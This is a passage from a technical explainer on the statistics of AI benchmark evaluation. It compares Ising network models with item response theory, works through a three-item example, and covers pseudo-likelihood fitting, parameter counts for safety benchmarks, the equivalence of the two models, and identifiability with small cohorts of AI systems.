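This is a logistic regression of item $j$ on all the other items, as Epskamp and colleagues point out. The results on those items replace ability, which was the predictor in the 2PL. The threshold is the log-odds of passing item $j$ for a system that fails everything else, and the edge $\omega_{jk}$ is the amount that a pass on item $k$ adds to those log-odds. A pass on item $j$ adds the same amount to the log-odds of passing item $k$.

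The size of an edge doesn't depend on which other items the system passed. So if passing items 1 and 2 together indicates a skill that passing either one alone does not, a model with only pairwise edges can't fully represent that pattern.

### Three linked items

In an Ising model of three items, each item might have a threshold of −1 and each pair an edge of 1. A system that fails two of the items then has log-odds of −1 on the third, which is a 27% chance of passing. If it passes one of the two, the log-odds are −1 + 1 = 0 and the chance is 50%. If it passes both, the log-odds are −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 and the chance is 73%.

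There are eight possible patterns:

| Items passed | Thresholds plus edges | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 23.8% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.368 | 8.7% |
| 2 | −1 | 0.368 | 8.7% |
| 3 | −1 | 0.368 | 8.7% |
| 1 and 2 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0.368 | 8.7% |
| 1 and 3 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0.368 | 8.7% |
| 2 and 3 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0.368 | 8.7% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −3 + 3 = 0 | 1 | 23.8% |

The exponentials add up to $Z = 4.207$. Each item has a pass rate of 50%, so if the items were independent, every pattern would have a probability of 12.5%. With the edges, passing everything and failing everything are each almost twice as likely. Somebody who saw only the answers might well conclude that the cohort contained strong and weak systems. A suitable item response model would give exactly the same eight probabilities.

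A missing edge between two items means that their results are unrelated once we know the results on all the other items. The two items can still be correlated overall. If we remove the edge between items 1 and 3, leaving only the edges between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, systems that pass item 1 still pass item 3 more often than systems that fail item 1 (41% against 35%), because both results are linked to the result on item 2. But among systems with the same result on item 2, the result on item 1 doesn't help predict the result on item 3.

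Edges therefore depend on which items are in the test. If the evaluator had left out item 2, the same systems would show an edge of 0.24 between items 1 and 3, although the full model has no edge between them. AI benchmarks are usually samples from a much larger set of possible questions, so an edge between two items could always result from something the benchmark left out.

### Coding answers as 0/1 or −1/+1

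Physicists code the two states of a magnet as −1 and +1, and many psychologists do the same with answers. Haslbeck, Epskamp and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting the Ising Model*, give the formulas for converting one version into the other. With stars for the −1/+1 version,

$$\omega^*_{jk}=\tfrac14\,\omega_{jk},\qquad \tau^*_j=\tfrac12\,\tau_j+\tfrac14\sum_{k\neq j}\omega_{jk}.$$

In the three-item example, the edges become 0.25 and the thresholds become −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. All eight probabilities stay the same, so both codings fit any data equally well. But a reader who put parameters from a paper that uses one coding into the formula for the other would get wrong probabilities.

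The parameters also mean different things under the two codings. With 0/1 coding, an edge counts toward the sum only when the system passes both items, and an item's threshold is the log-odds of a pass when the system fails all the others. With −1/+1 coding, a positive edge makes the system more likely to pass both items or fail both. The threshold is then half the log-odds of a pass, averaged over every combination of results on the other items with equal weight. It is only a rough guide to the item's average result, although Haslbeck and colleagues say that it indicates this average. For example, an item with a threshold of 0 will have a pass rate above 50% if it has positive edges to easy items.

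The difference matters most when somebody asks what would happen if the links were stronger. Here is the three-item example again, with every edge doubled and the thresholds left alone:

| | No passes | One | Two | Three | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 26% | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| Edges doubled, 0/1 coding | 4% | 4% | 12% | 80% | 89% |
| Edges doubled, −1/+1 coding | 36% | 14% | 14% | 36% | 50% |

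Stronger links make systems pass nearly everything under 0/1 coding, but under −1/+1 coding they divide the cohort into systems that pass everything and systems that fail everything, without changing the average. Haslbeck and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations with ten items. They use it to criticise an earlier conclusion in psychiatry, that more densely linked symptoms mean more symptoms and so a sicker patient. That conclusion holds only under 0/1 coding. The same criticism would apply to a claim that a group of AI systems is safer because its refusals are more tightly linked.

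The sign of an edge also depends on which answer counts as a pass, since reversing the scoring of one item changes the sign of all its edges. If a pass means refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless one, a negative edge between a harmful and a harmless request may only mean that some systems refuse more requests of both kinds.

### Why the normalising constant is a problem

Fitting the model means finding the thresholds and edges that make the observed rows most probable, and each row's probability contains $Z$. Changing one edge changes the probability of every pattern, so the analyst has to recompute $Z$ at each step of the search. Item response theory doesn't need $Z$ because, under local independence, multiplying the probabilities of the separate answers already gives a proper probability for the row.

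For 20 items, $Z$ has just over a million terms. For 300 items, it has more than 2 × 10⁹⁰, as *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* notes, which is too many for any computer to add up.

An analyst can avoid computing $Z$ by simulating answers from the Ising model, starting with any pattern and repeatedly redrawing one item at a time from its conditional probability. The analyst then compares the share of test-takers who passed both items of a pair with the share in the simulated answers, and raises the edge between the items if the simulated share is too low. *Inverse generalized spin models of answers to questionnaires* (Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2026) fits models to eleven questionnaires this way. It also proves that the log-likelihood is concave, so the search can't get stuck at a local peak as it can with the 2PL.

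(They also extend the model to graded answers, much as the graded response model extends the 2PL. Their best-performing version adds a second kind of edge, for pairs of questions that tend to draw extreme answers together. It needs about twice as many parameters.)

### Regressing each item on the others

The more common solution is to give up on the probability of the whole row and use the conditional probabilities, which don't contain $Z$. Multiplying them together gives the pseudo-likelihood:

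$$\text{PL}=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{M}P\bigl(x_{ij}\mid \text{the other answers of system } i\bigr).$$

In the three-item example, the pseudo-likelihoods of all eight patterns add up to 1.18, so they aren't true probabilities. Passing everything has a pseudo-likelihood of 0.73³ = 0.39 but a true probability of 0.24. Each link enters the product twice, once from each end. With enough test-takers, maximising the pseudo-likelihood still leads to the right parameters, but *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* warns that it is often a poor approximation and can work badly even when the links are only moderately strong.

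In practice, analysts often run a separate logistic regression for each item. The standard version in psychology is eLasso, published in 2014:

1. Choose an item and regress it on all the others, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its edges. This penalty, the lasso, sets weak edges to exactly zero.
2. Repeat this with a range of penalties, and keep the one with the best value of the extended Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of edges.
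3. Do the same for every other item. Each pair of items now has two estimates of its edge, one from each regression.
4. Keep the edge if both estimates are nonzero (or, under a looser rule, if either is), and average the two.

In *Objective Bayesian Edge Screening and Structure Selection for Ising Networks*, Marsman, Huth and colleagues (2022) object that eLasso returns a single network without measuring how uncertain it is. Twenty items have 190 possible edges and therefore 2¹⁹⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷) possible networks, many of which may explain the data about equally well. The lasso doesn't give usable standard errors for the edges either.

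Marsman and colleagues instead use Bayesian edge selection. Each edge has a prior with two parts, a narrow "spike" around zero for edges that are absent or negligible and a wide "slab" for real ones. The posterior gives the probability that each edge belongs to the slab, so an analyst can report that an edge is 95% or 55% likely to exist. They still use the pseudo-likelihood to avoid $Z$. They first screen for promising edges and then explore only the networks that those edges can form. They prove that if the spike's width stays fixed as the number of test-takers grows, the method doesn't reliably select the right network.

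None of these methods corrects for a badly chosen cohort. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* deals with studies that include only people whose total score reaches some cutoff. Suppose we keep only the systems in the three-item example that pass at least two items. Any system that fails item 1 must then have passed item 2, while only 79% of those that pass item 1 also pass item 2. The two items now look negatively linked, although the true edge is positive. An evaluator who tests only the top systems on a leaderboard could find the same kind of false negative link.

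### A fit to human answers

The verbal-aggression data in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* are an example of an Ising fit under good conditions. The 316 respondents read about four frustrating situations, such as a bus that fails to stop, and said for each whether they would want to curse, scold or shout. The model for these 12 items has 12 thresholds and 66 edges, or 78 parameters.

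The analysis used spike-and-slab priors and a sampling method that cancels $Z$ by simulating an artificial dataset for each proposed set of parameters. The analysis shrank 45 of the 66 edges towards zero and gave the other 21 positive values. The three strongest edges each link the same reaction (scolding, cursing or shouting) across the bus and missed-train situations.

This result is sensible, but it is weak evidence that one reaction causes another. The strongest links are between questions that differ only in the situation, and people's tendency to scold would produce these links even if no answer influenced another. The chapter also acknowledges that there was no good way to check the accuracy of its sampling method. $Z$ could have been computed exactly, though, and an exact fit would have provided that check. The chapter counts the patterns of the whole table of answers, but the respondents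 are independent, so the calculation only needs the $2^{12}$ = 4,096 patterns of a single row.

### Far more parameters than answers

An Ising model for $M$ items has $M$ thresholds and $M(M-1)/2$ edges, for a total of $M(M+1)/2$ parameters. For a benchmark with 398 items, that is 79,401 parameters. If 81 systems take the benchmark, they give 81 × 398 = 32,238 answers, so the model has about two and a half parameters for every answer. The 2PL has 796 item parameters for the same benchmark.

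Of the four safety benchmarks in the table below, only the shortest, SimpleSafetyTests, has more answers than parameters. The other three have fewer answers per parameter than the 398-item example. The sizes of the AI matrices come from *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), in which Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues fitted the 2PL, not an Ising model, to those matrices.

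| Test | Test-takers | Items | Answers | Ising parameters | Answers per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 316 people | 12 | 3,792 | 78 | 49 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 systems | 100 | 7,700 | 5,050 | 1.5 |
| HarmBench | 77 systems | 400 | 30,800 | 80,200 | 0.38 |
| WMDP, biology part | 29 systems | 1,273 | 36,917 | 810,901 | 0.05 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 systems | 5,694 | 466,908 | 16,213,665 | 0.03 |

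Longer benchmarks make this worse. With $N$ systems and $M$ items, there are $2N/(M+1)$ answers per parameter, so only more systems can improve the ratio. With 398 items, even the 192 systems in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* would give slightly less than one answer per parameter. Epskamp and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that the sample should be three times the number of parameters. The verbal-aggression study meets it, since it has 316 people and needs 234. The 398-item benchmark would need about 238,000 systems.

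Each item's regression has 397 predictors but only 81 rows, so without a further restriction, countless sets of edges would fit the answers perfectly. There are three main ways to restrict the edges.

**Sparsity.** The analyst assumes that most edges are zero. If each item had four neighbours on average, the 398 items would need 796 edges and 398 thresholds, or 1,194 parameters. Finding the right 796 edges among the 79,003 possible ones is difficult. With 81 systems and the usual settings, an extra edge improves eLasso's criterion only if it makes the observed answers to an item roughly 40 times as probable, so eLasso will miss most weak edges.

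Sparsity is also the wrong assumption if something affects all the items at once, because then every pair should have an edge. In that case, Epskamp and colleagues recommend ridge regression instead, which penalises the squares of the edge weights and so shrinks them all without removing any. They simulated 500 test-takers answering 10 items, once with two underlying abilities and once with a sparse network. The mixture of ridge and lasso penalties that best predicted held-out answers was pure ridge for the data with abilities and almost pure lasso for the data from the network.

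Grouping items by topic reduces the number of edge values. All pairs of items within a topic can share one value, and all pairs that link the same two topics can share another. With ten topics, the 398-item benchmark needs 398 thresholds, 10 edge values within topics and 45 between them, or 453 parameters. The simplest version uses a single edge value for all pairs, as in the three-item example. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) calls this the Curie–Weiss model. The total contribution of its edges depends only on the number of passes, which makes $Z$ easy to compute.

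The analyst has to choose the topics, and a bad choice can hide the most interesting links. Grouping the verbal-aggression items by situation, for example, would have averaged away the strong edges between the same reaction in different situations. On a safety benchmark, grouping prompts by type of harm could hide the links between prompts that use the same jailbreak.

**Low-rank edges.** The analyst gives each item a number $a_j$ and sets $\omega_{jk}=a_ja_k$ instead of estimating each edge separately. Items with large values have strong links to each other and weaker ones to the rest. For 398 items, this takes 796 parameters, the same as the 2PL, because the $a_j$ act as discriminations in an equivalent item response model. Giving each item several numbers and adding up the products allows more complicated patterns. With three numbers per item, the model still has only about 1,600 parameters.

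Low-rank edges suit influences that many items share, but they represent isolated links inefficiently. Two near-identical questions that have little to do with the rest of the test would need a separate set of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Sparse edges handle such a pair easily but handle broad influences badly. An analyst can combine the two, using a low-rank part for what most items have in common and a few separate edges for the pairs that remain linked. The analyst then also has to estimate from the data how much of each link belongs to each part.

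## Can the data tell a hidden ability from a network of linked items?

An Ising model with low-rank edges is an item response model in different notation, apart from an assumption about how ability is distributed. When the two match exactly, testing more systems on the same items can't show which description is right.

### From edges to an ability

Suppose that every edge is a product, $\omega_{jk}=a_ja_k$, and write $t=\sum_j a_jx_j$ for the weighted sum of a system's passes. Squaring $t$ produces the product for each pair of items twice, plus a term for each item on its own. Since $x_j^2=x_j$ for answers of 0 and 1, the edges add up to

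$$\sum_{j<k}a_ja_k\,x_jx_k=\tfrac12t^2-\tfrac12\sum_j a_j^2x_j.$$

The last sum only adjusts the thresholds. All the linking between items is in $t^2$, and a standard integral gets rid of the square:

$$e^{t^2/2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int e^{t\theta-\theta^2/2}\,d\theta.$$

Marsman and colleagues credit this step to the mathematician Mark Kac, who applied it in 1968 to the Ising model with equal edges. On the right-hand side $t$ appears only in $t\theta$, which has one term per item, so for any fixed $\theta$ the probability of a row splits into a separate factor for each item. Collecting the terms gives

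$$P(x)=\int \prod_j P_j(\theta)^{x_j}\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)^{1-x_j} f(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad P_j(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j\theta+\tau_j-a_j^2/2)}}.$$

This is the 2PL with discriminations $a_j$ and difficulties $a_j/2-\tau_j/a_j$. We introduced $\theta$ only as a variable to integrate over, but it has the role of ability in this model.

The unusual part is the ability distribution $f$. Writing $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, it is

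$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\varphi(\theta)\prod_j\bigl(1+e^{a_j\theta+\tau_j-a_j^2/2}\bigr).$$

An analyst fitting the 2PL usually chooses the ability distribution separately from the items, but here the items determine it. Multiplying out the product shows that $f$ is a mixture of normal distributions, each with standard deviation 1 and centred on a possible value of $t$.

### The three-item example again

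In the three-item example, every threshold is −1 and every edge is 1, so each $a_j$ is 1 and each difficulty is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. With equal discriminations, the 2PL becomes the Rasch model. The ability distribution has one component for each possible number of passes:

| Passes | Share of systems | Ability of these systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.8% | Normal, mean 0 |
| 1 | 26.2% | Normal, mean 1 |
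| 2 | 26.2% | Normal, mean 2 |
| 3 | 23.8% | Normal, mean 3 |

Together the four components form a single broad hump with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.48. For a system that passes only item 1, the integral contributes $e^{1/2}$ and the item contributes $e^{-1.5}$. Their product is $e^{-1}=0.368$ before dividing by $Z$, the same value as in the Ising model. The other seven patterns also match.

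Truong and Koyejo ask what it would mean to say a system has a reasoning ability of 2.3. The algebra is consistent with two interpretations. In item response theory, the number describes a capacity that helped produce the answers, whereas in a network model it summarises a pattern of answers that need not come from a single capacity.

### Several abilities

If each edge is a sum of $K$ products, removing the $K$ squares takes $K$ integrals, which gives multidimensional IRT with $K$ abilities. Every Ising model can be written this way. An item's link to itself (the diagonal of the edge matrix) doesn't affect the probabilities, since the threshold can absorb it, so the analyst can raise the diagonal until the matrix is a sum of such products.

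The abilities in the equivalent model can be strange. Removing the edge between items 1 and 3 from the example leaves a chain. The equivalent model then has two abilities, with discriminations of 0.84, 1.19 and 0.84 on one and 0.84, 0 and −0.84 on the other. The products of the discriminations for items 1 and 3 cancel (0.84² − 0.84² = 0), which is how the model represents a missing edge. For a similar chain, Epskamp and colleagues interpret one ability as what all three items have in common and the other as a contrast between the two ends. A chain of ten items has only nine edges, but this construction needs nine abilities to reproduce it. Hardly anyone would propose those nine abilities as a theory of what the items measure, so one of two exactly equivalent models can still be much simpler than the other.

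The choice of diagonal can also change the number of abilities and the items' discriminations. With all three edges equal to 1, a diagonal of 1s gives one ability. Raising item 1's diagonal entry to 2 adds a second ability that only item 1 uses, but the probabilities of all eight response patterns stay the same. Marsman and colleagues show two choices of diagonal that give very different discriminations for the same network. Analysts can sensibly choose the fewest abilities that reproduce the edges, but the data don't require that choice.

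### When the two models differ

Most IRT software assumes that ability follows a normal distribution, and under that assumption the equivalence is no longer exact. Three items are too few to reveal the difference. A Rasch model with normally distributed ability (mean 1.5, standard deviation about 1.53) gives the eight response patterns the same probabilities as the mixture does.

With more items, the difference becomes visible if the edges are strong enough. Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 test-takers on 20 items with equal edges, repeated this 25 times at each of a range of edge strengths, and fitted a Rasch model with normally distributed abilities. The model fitted well for edges up to about 0.22 and clearly misfitted from about 0.26 (edge strengths converted to 0/1 coding). At 0.32, the true ability distribution has two peaks, one for test-takers who pass nearly everything and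 one for those who fail nearly everything. A mixture of two normal distributions fitted such data much better, so a poor fit may only mean that the model assumed the wrong ability distribution. A cohort of 100 systems would often be too small to reveal the misfit.

Checking whether the edges are sparse is a more promising way to distinguish the models, since a single ability that affects every item would link every pair of items. In the simulation that compared ridge and lasso penalties, Epskamp and colleagues also examined the eigenvalues of the estimated edge matrix, which measure how much of the matrix each separate ability could account for. Two eigenvalues stood out when two abilities had generated the answers, and none stood out when a sparse network had generated them.

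Long tests make this much harder. On a test of 400 items, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, passing one more item raises an average system's estimated ability by about 0.01, so it raises the log-odds of passing any other item by only about 0.01. Every pair of items has an edge, but each edge is so weak that a lasso penalty would remove it. An estimated network with few edges is therefore compatible with a single ability behind all the items.

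*Discovery*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, seems inconsistent on this question. It explains that a common cause produces a fully connected network, but then treats a sparse network of partial correlations as favouring a common cause and a dense one as evidence of direct links. The individual edges in a long test are weak, which would explain how a common cause can look sparse. But that doesn't justify treating a dense network as evidence of direct links, because a dense network could just as well come from several abilities. The chapter also gives better, more cautious advice, which is to choose between the structures by their simplicity, by how well they predict held-out answers and by what is known about the items.

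The two descriptions also behave differently when the test changes. Edges depend on which items are in the test, so dropping item 3 from the example raises the edge between items 1 and 2 from 1 to 1.24. In the Rasch version, both difficulties stay at 1.5 and the ability distribution stays the same. Adding items causes a worse problem for the network. If every edge is 1 and the thresholds keep every pass rate at 50%, 48% of systems would pass everything or fail everything with three items, and 88% would with ten. Marsman and colleagues point out that edges have to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items to avoid this. Evaluators often add and remove benchmark items, so this is a practical reason to prefer the item response version even when both fit equally well, but it isn't evidence about which one describes the cause.

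### Related abilities or one general ability?

Different hidden structures can be just as hard to tell apart. *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of four items that measure two positively correlated abilities, two items for each. The two abilities may simply be related, or all four items may depend on a general ability, with each pair also depending on its own specific ability. Psychometricians call the second structure a bifactor model.

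Suppose that mathematical and coding ability have a correlation of 0.64. Let $g$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ be three unrelated abilities, each with a standard normal distribution, and write

$$\theta_{\text{maths}}=0.8\,g+0.6\,s_1,\qquad \theta_{\text{coding}}=0.8\,g+0.6\,s_2.$$

Each sum has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Substituting these sums into the item response model replaces a mathematics item's discrimination of 1 with discriminations of 0.8 on general ability and 0.6 on the specific ability, but does not change any system's chance of passing any item. One evaluator could therefore report "two related skills" and another "a general factor", and no set of answers to these items could show that either was wrong.

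A full bifactor model also lets the ratio of 0.8 to 0.6 vary from item to item. It fits at least as well as the model with two correlated abilities because it includes that model as a special case. A slightly better fit is therefore poor evidence for a general ability.

The correlation in this example is positive. The correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones might be negative. A model with more of the shared factor would then do better at one and worse at the other, so "general safety" would be a misleading name for that factor.

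With more abilities, the data can sometimes rule out a single general factor. If four abilities share only $g$, each correlation must be a product of two numbers, one for each ability. Then $r_{12}r_{34}=r_{13}r_{24}=r_{14}r_{23}$, where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between abilities 1 and 2, and so on. This is a version of the test that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed for general intelligence in 1904. Passing it shows only that a general factor is possible. If abilities 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, as do 3 and 4, and all the other correlations are 0.3, the products are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.09, so one general factor can't explain the correlations.

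### Different causes, same correlations

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Marsman and colleagues note that three theories of why this happens all predict that a model with one common factor will fit the test scores. Spearman thought that general intelligence affects performance on all the tests. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller mental processes. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which skills strengthen one another as a person develops. For example, a child who reads better learns more from mathematics books, and the mathematics may help the child read harder texts.

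Suppose three skills have unrelated potentials that vary equally across a large group of learners. Under mutualism, each skill ends up at its own potential plus 0.3 times the level of each of the other two. Any two skills then have a correlation of 0.76. A single common factor reproduces these correlations perfectly, although the calculation includes no general ability.

How researchers select the cohort can have the same effect. Kruis and Maris described a selection process that produces the equal-edge Ising model from unrelated answers. In the three-item example, suppose each system has an independent 50% chance of passing each item, and an evaluator keeps every system that passes all three or none, plus a random 36.8% of the rest. The remaining systems have exactly the eight pattern probabilities in the example, although there is no hidden ability and no influence between items. Something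 similar could happen if an evaluator collected flagship systems and cheap small ones but left out most of those in between.

The two explanations predict different results when somebody changes one item, as with the pill that acts directly only on sleep. In the three-item example, 65% of the systems that pass item 1 also pass item 2, under either explanation. Now suppose somebody could force every system to pass item 1. If the answers influence each other as the Ising model describes, this adds a constant 1 to the thresholds of items 2 and 3, and the pass rate on item 2 rises from 50% to 65%. If ability causes the answers, the pass rate on item 2 stays at 50%, because a forced pass doesn't make any system more able.

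### What could link two benchmark items?

Most AI benchmarks run each item in a fresh session, with no training in between, so we know without testing that giving a system the solution to item 1 would not change its result on item 2. A network in which the answers influence one another is therefore false for these benchmarks, even if an Ising model fits the data well.

The edges could still reflect something that happened during training. *Discovery* suggests that mastering the skill behind one item may make another item solvable. The link would then be between skills, and the answers would only show which skills a system has. Learning algebra might make it easier to learn physics from later training data, similar to how children's abilities are thought to develop under mutualism. But two items will also have an edge if both need the same skill, or if the same website had both solutions and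 only some developers included it in their training data. The response matrix contains only the end result, so it can't show which of these happened.

Agentic tasks are different because their steps share a session. To repair a program, an agent may have to find the faulty file, write a fix and then run the tests. If an evaluator scores each step as an item, a failure to find the file can directly cause the later failures. A network of linked items is therefore a plausible causal explanation here, and the evaluator can easily test it by telling the agent which file is faulty. If the agent then writes a good fix much more often, the link is at least partly direct. If its success rate barely changes, results on the two steps were probably correlated for some other reason, such as some agents being better programmers.

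An Ising model still doesn't describe the direction of this influence. Its edges are symmetric, but finding the file affects the later fix and not the reverse. The model might reproduce the probability of every pattern and still wrongly predict what would happen if the evaluator supplied a finished fix.

### Training on some items and watching others

To test links between skills, researchers have to change a skill, usually by training the system. *Validity* lists changes to the training data or objective, supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and reinforcement learning as ways to intervene on AI systems, but says that clean interventions are rare in practice. Developers have an advantage over psychologists because they can start from identical copies of the same system.

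A basic experiment would train one copy on mathematics problems and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then give both copies new items on mathematics, physics, coding and history. The explanations predict different changes:

- If the training only teaches the kind of item it contains, mathematics improves and the other subjects don't. The trained copy then does better on mathematics than its estimated overall ability predicts, which would show up as differential item functioning.
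- Raising a general ability improves all the subjects. Under the 2PL, the log-odds of passing each item should rise in proportion to its discrimination.
- In a sparse network of skills, the gains spread along particular links, perhaps to physics and coding but hardly to history.

In the mutualism calculation above, raising the potential of one skill by 1 raises that skill by 1.35 and each of the others by 0.58. If a common cause produced the same correlations instead, training that affected only one skill would not change the others.

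The experiment's weak point is its assumption that training changes one skill alone. Marsman and colleagues note that intervening on an item separates the explanations only if the items do not affect the latent variable. Practice on mathematics problems may well improve general reasoning, which would then help with physics. In that case, both explanations predict that the gains will spread. The pattern of gains may not separate them either, because when the edge weights are products $a_ja_k$, the items with the strongest links also have the highest discriminations. A sparse network would be easier to recognise, since it predicts gains on some items and none on others.

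Fine-tuning can also teach a system to follow the answer format, or make it forget things it could do before. Training the comparison copy on unrelated material in the same format would help control for the effect of learning the format. Repeating the experiment in reverse, from physics to mathematics, would show whether the influence runs both ways. Researchers would also need several training sets for each skill, because a single successful transfer might come from a few overlapping problems.

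Research on people has already looked at one part of a network at a time. Epskamp and colleagues cite depression research that identified factors that seem to affect individual symptoms separately. They also suggest changing the strength of the links or taking frequent measurements over time. In an agentic task, an evaluator could weaken a link by having a fresh agent take over between steps with a corrected record of the work so far.

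Measuring over time is especially easy with AI systems, because developers save checkpoints, copies of a system at successive stages of training. If mathematics improves shortly before physics in run after run, one skill may have led to the other, but a single rising ability would produce the same order if the mathematics items were easier. A much better test would be to change the amount of mathematics in the training data and check whether the improvement in physics changes too.

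## Can the parameters be estimated from so few AI systems?

An item response model has far fewer parameters than an Ising model of the same benchmark, but we still can't always estimate them. Sometimes different parameter values give every system the same chance of passing every item, so analysts have to choose between them by convention, however much data they have. Other parameters are identifiable, but estimating them well takes more systems than most evaluators have.

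### Origin, unit and direction

Suppose we multiply every ability by a number $k$ and add a constant $c$, so that $\theta'=k\theta+c$. If we do the same to the difficulties and divide the discriminations by $k$, the log-odds under the 2PL don't change:

$$a_j'(\theta_i'-b_j')=\frac{a_j}{k}\bigl(k\theta_i+c-kb_j-c\bigr)=a_j(\theta_i-b_j).$$

The constant $c$ moves the origin of the scale and $k$ changes its unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Setting $k=-1$ reverses the scale, so the strongest system has the lowest ability and every discrimination changes sign, but the predictions are the same.

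Analysts usually give abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This fixes the origin and unit of the scale but not its direction, as *$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) notes. Most analysts therefore also require discriminations to be positive. That is sensible for a mathematics test, but a safety suite may contain some items that a system passes by refusing and others that it passes by answering. Some discriminations should then be negative, and it is better to fix the direction with one chosen item or benchmark.

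*Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (Paganin, Paciorek and colleagues, 2021) uses a different convention, in which the difficulties add up to 0 and the discriminations multiply to 1. Political scientists often fix the positions of two individuals instead, much as Celsius fixed the freezing and boiling points of water.

The standard convention sets the cohort's mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so the scale depends on the cohort. Suppose a system has ability 1 and an item has difficulty 2 and discrimination 1. An evaluator later fits the model to a newer cohort, whose abilities on the old scale have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. On the new scale, the system's ability is 0 and the item's discrimination is 0.5, while its difficulty happens to stay at 2. The log-odds of a pass are −1 on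 both scales, so the lower numbers don't mean that the system has got worse or that the item is less useful.

Changing the origin or unit never changes the order of the abilities, difficulties or discriminations. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) states a similar theorem with the intercept $d_j$ in place of the difficulty, but that version fails unless something fixes the origin. Suppose two items have discriminations of 0.5 and 2 and intercepts of 0.2 and 0. If we lower every ability by 1 and add each item's discrimination to its intercept, all the probabilities stay the same, but the intercepts become 0.7 and 2, so their order reverses. This can happen because the intercept is the log-odds of a pass at ability 0 and the two items' curves cross, so the choice of zero point can decide which item looks easier.

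Reporting results in a natural unit, such as time, avoids some of the dependence on an arbitrary scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits an item response model with latent task difficulties, and it must also fix the scale by convention. But it reports a time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a given probability, which depends only on the probabilities and not on the choice of scale.

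### Rotating several abilities

The earlier switch from mathematics and coding to a general ability and a leaning towards coding is one case of a wider rule. If we write $\theta_i$ and $a_j$ as vectors, the log-odds are $a_j^\top\theta_i+d_j$. For any invertible matrix $H$, we can replace $\theta_i$ with $H\theta_i$ and $a_j$ with $(H^{-1})^\top a_j$:

$$\bigl((H^{-1})^\top a_j\bigr)^\top H\theta_i=a_j^\top H^{-1}H\theta_i=a_j^\top\theta_i.$$

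Even if the $K$ abilities are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, ruling out the rotations takes $K(K-1)/2$ more constraints, which is one for two abilities and ten for five. If the abilities can correlate, as in Chen and Zhang's version, even more constraints are needed.

Analysts set some discriminations to zero because they believe an item doesn't measure a particular ability, and Chen, Li and colleagues record these zeros in a table called a Q-matrix. Analysts set other discriminations to zero only for convenience. For example, the multidimensional fit in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses echelon constraints, which make one item depend only on the first ability, another only on the first two, and so on. These zeros stop the axes from rotating during the fit, but they aren't evidence of what the chosen items measure.

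Analysts can instead rotate the axes after fitting, as *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) does in a model that gives each detector of AI-written text five abilities. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) proves that, under certain conditions, the share of badly estimated discriminations falls to zero as the data grow, but only after the best possible rotation. Finding that rotation exactly would require knowing the true discriminations.

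### Too few rows

Tests for people often have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a few dozen items, while AI benchmarks often have many items and few AI systems. The total number of answers may be similar, but each item's curve depends directly only on the answers to that item. The table gives approximate standard errors for an item with a discrimination of 1, assuming that abilities follow a standard normal distribution and that we know them exactly.

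| Systems | Discrimination, item of difficulty 0 | Difficulty, same item | Discrimination, item of difficulty 2 | Difficulty, same item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

With 18 systems, as in the JailbreakBench matrix, an analyst could hardly distinguish a discrimination of 1 from 0 or 2. The true errors would be larger than the table shows, because its formula is accurate only for large samples and abilities have to be estimated too. Adding items to the benchmark wouldn't reduce these errors, but it would improve the ability estimates, so a benchmark can rank systems well even when its item parameter estimates are nearly worthless.

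### Estimates that run to infinity

Suppose four systems have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the two weaker ones fail an item that the two stronger ones pass. If the item's difficulty is 0, the 2PL gives these results a probability of 26% with a discrimination of 1, 85% with a discrimination of 5 and over 99.9% with a discrimination of 20. The fit keeps improving as the curve approaches a vertical step, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the discrimination is infinite. The difficulty isn't determined either, since a step anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 fits perfectly.

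This can easily happen by chance. An item with a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 would split these four systems perfectly at some point on the ability scale 57% of the time. Perfect splits become rarer as the cohort grows, but near-perfect splits also inflate the discrimination estimate. A benchmark with thousands of items will usually contain some.

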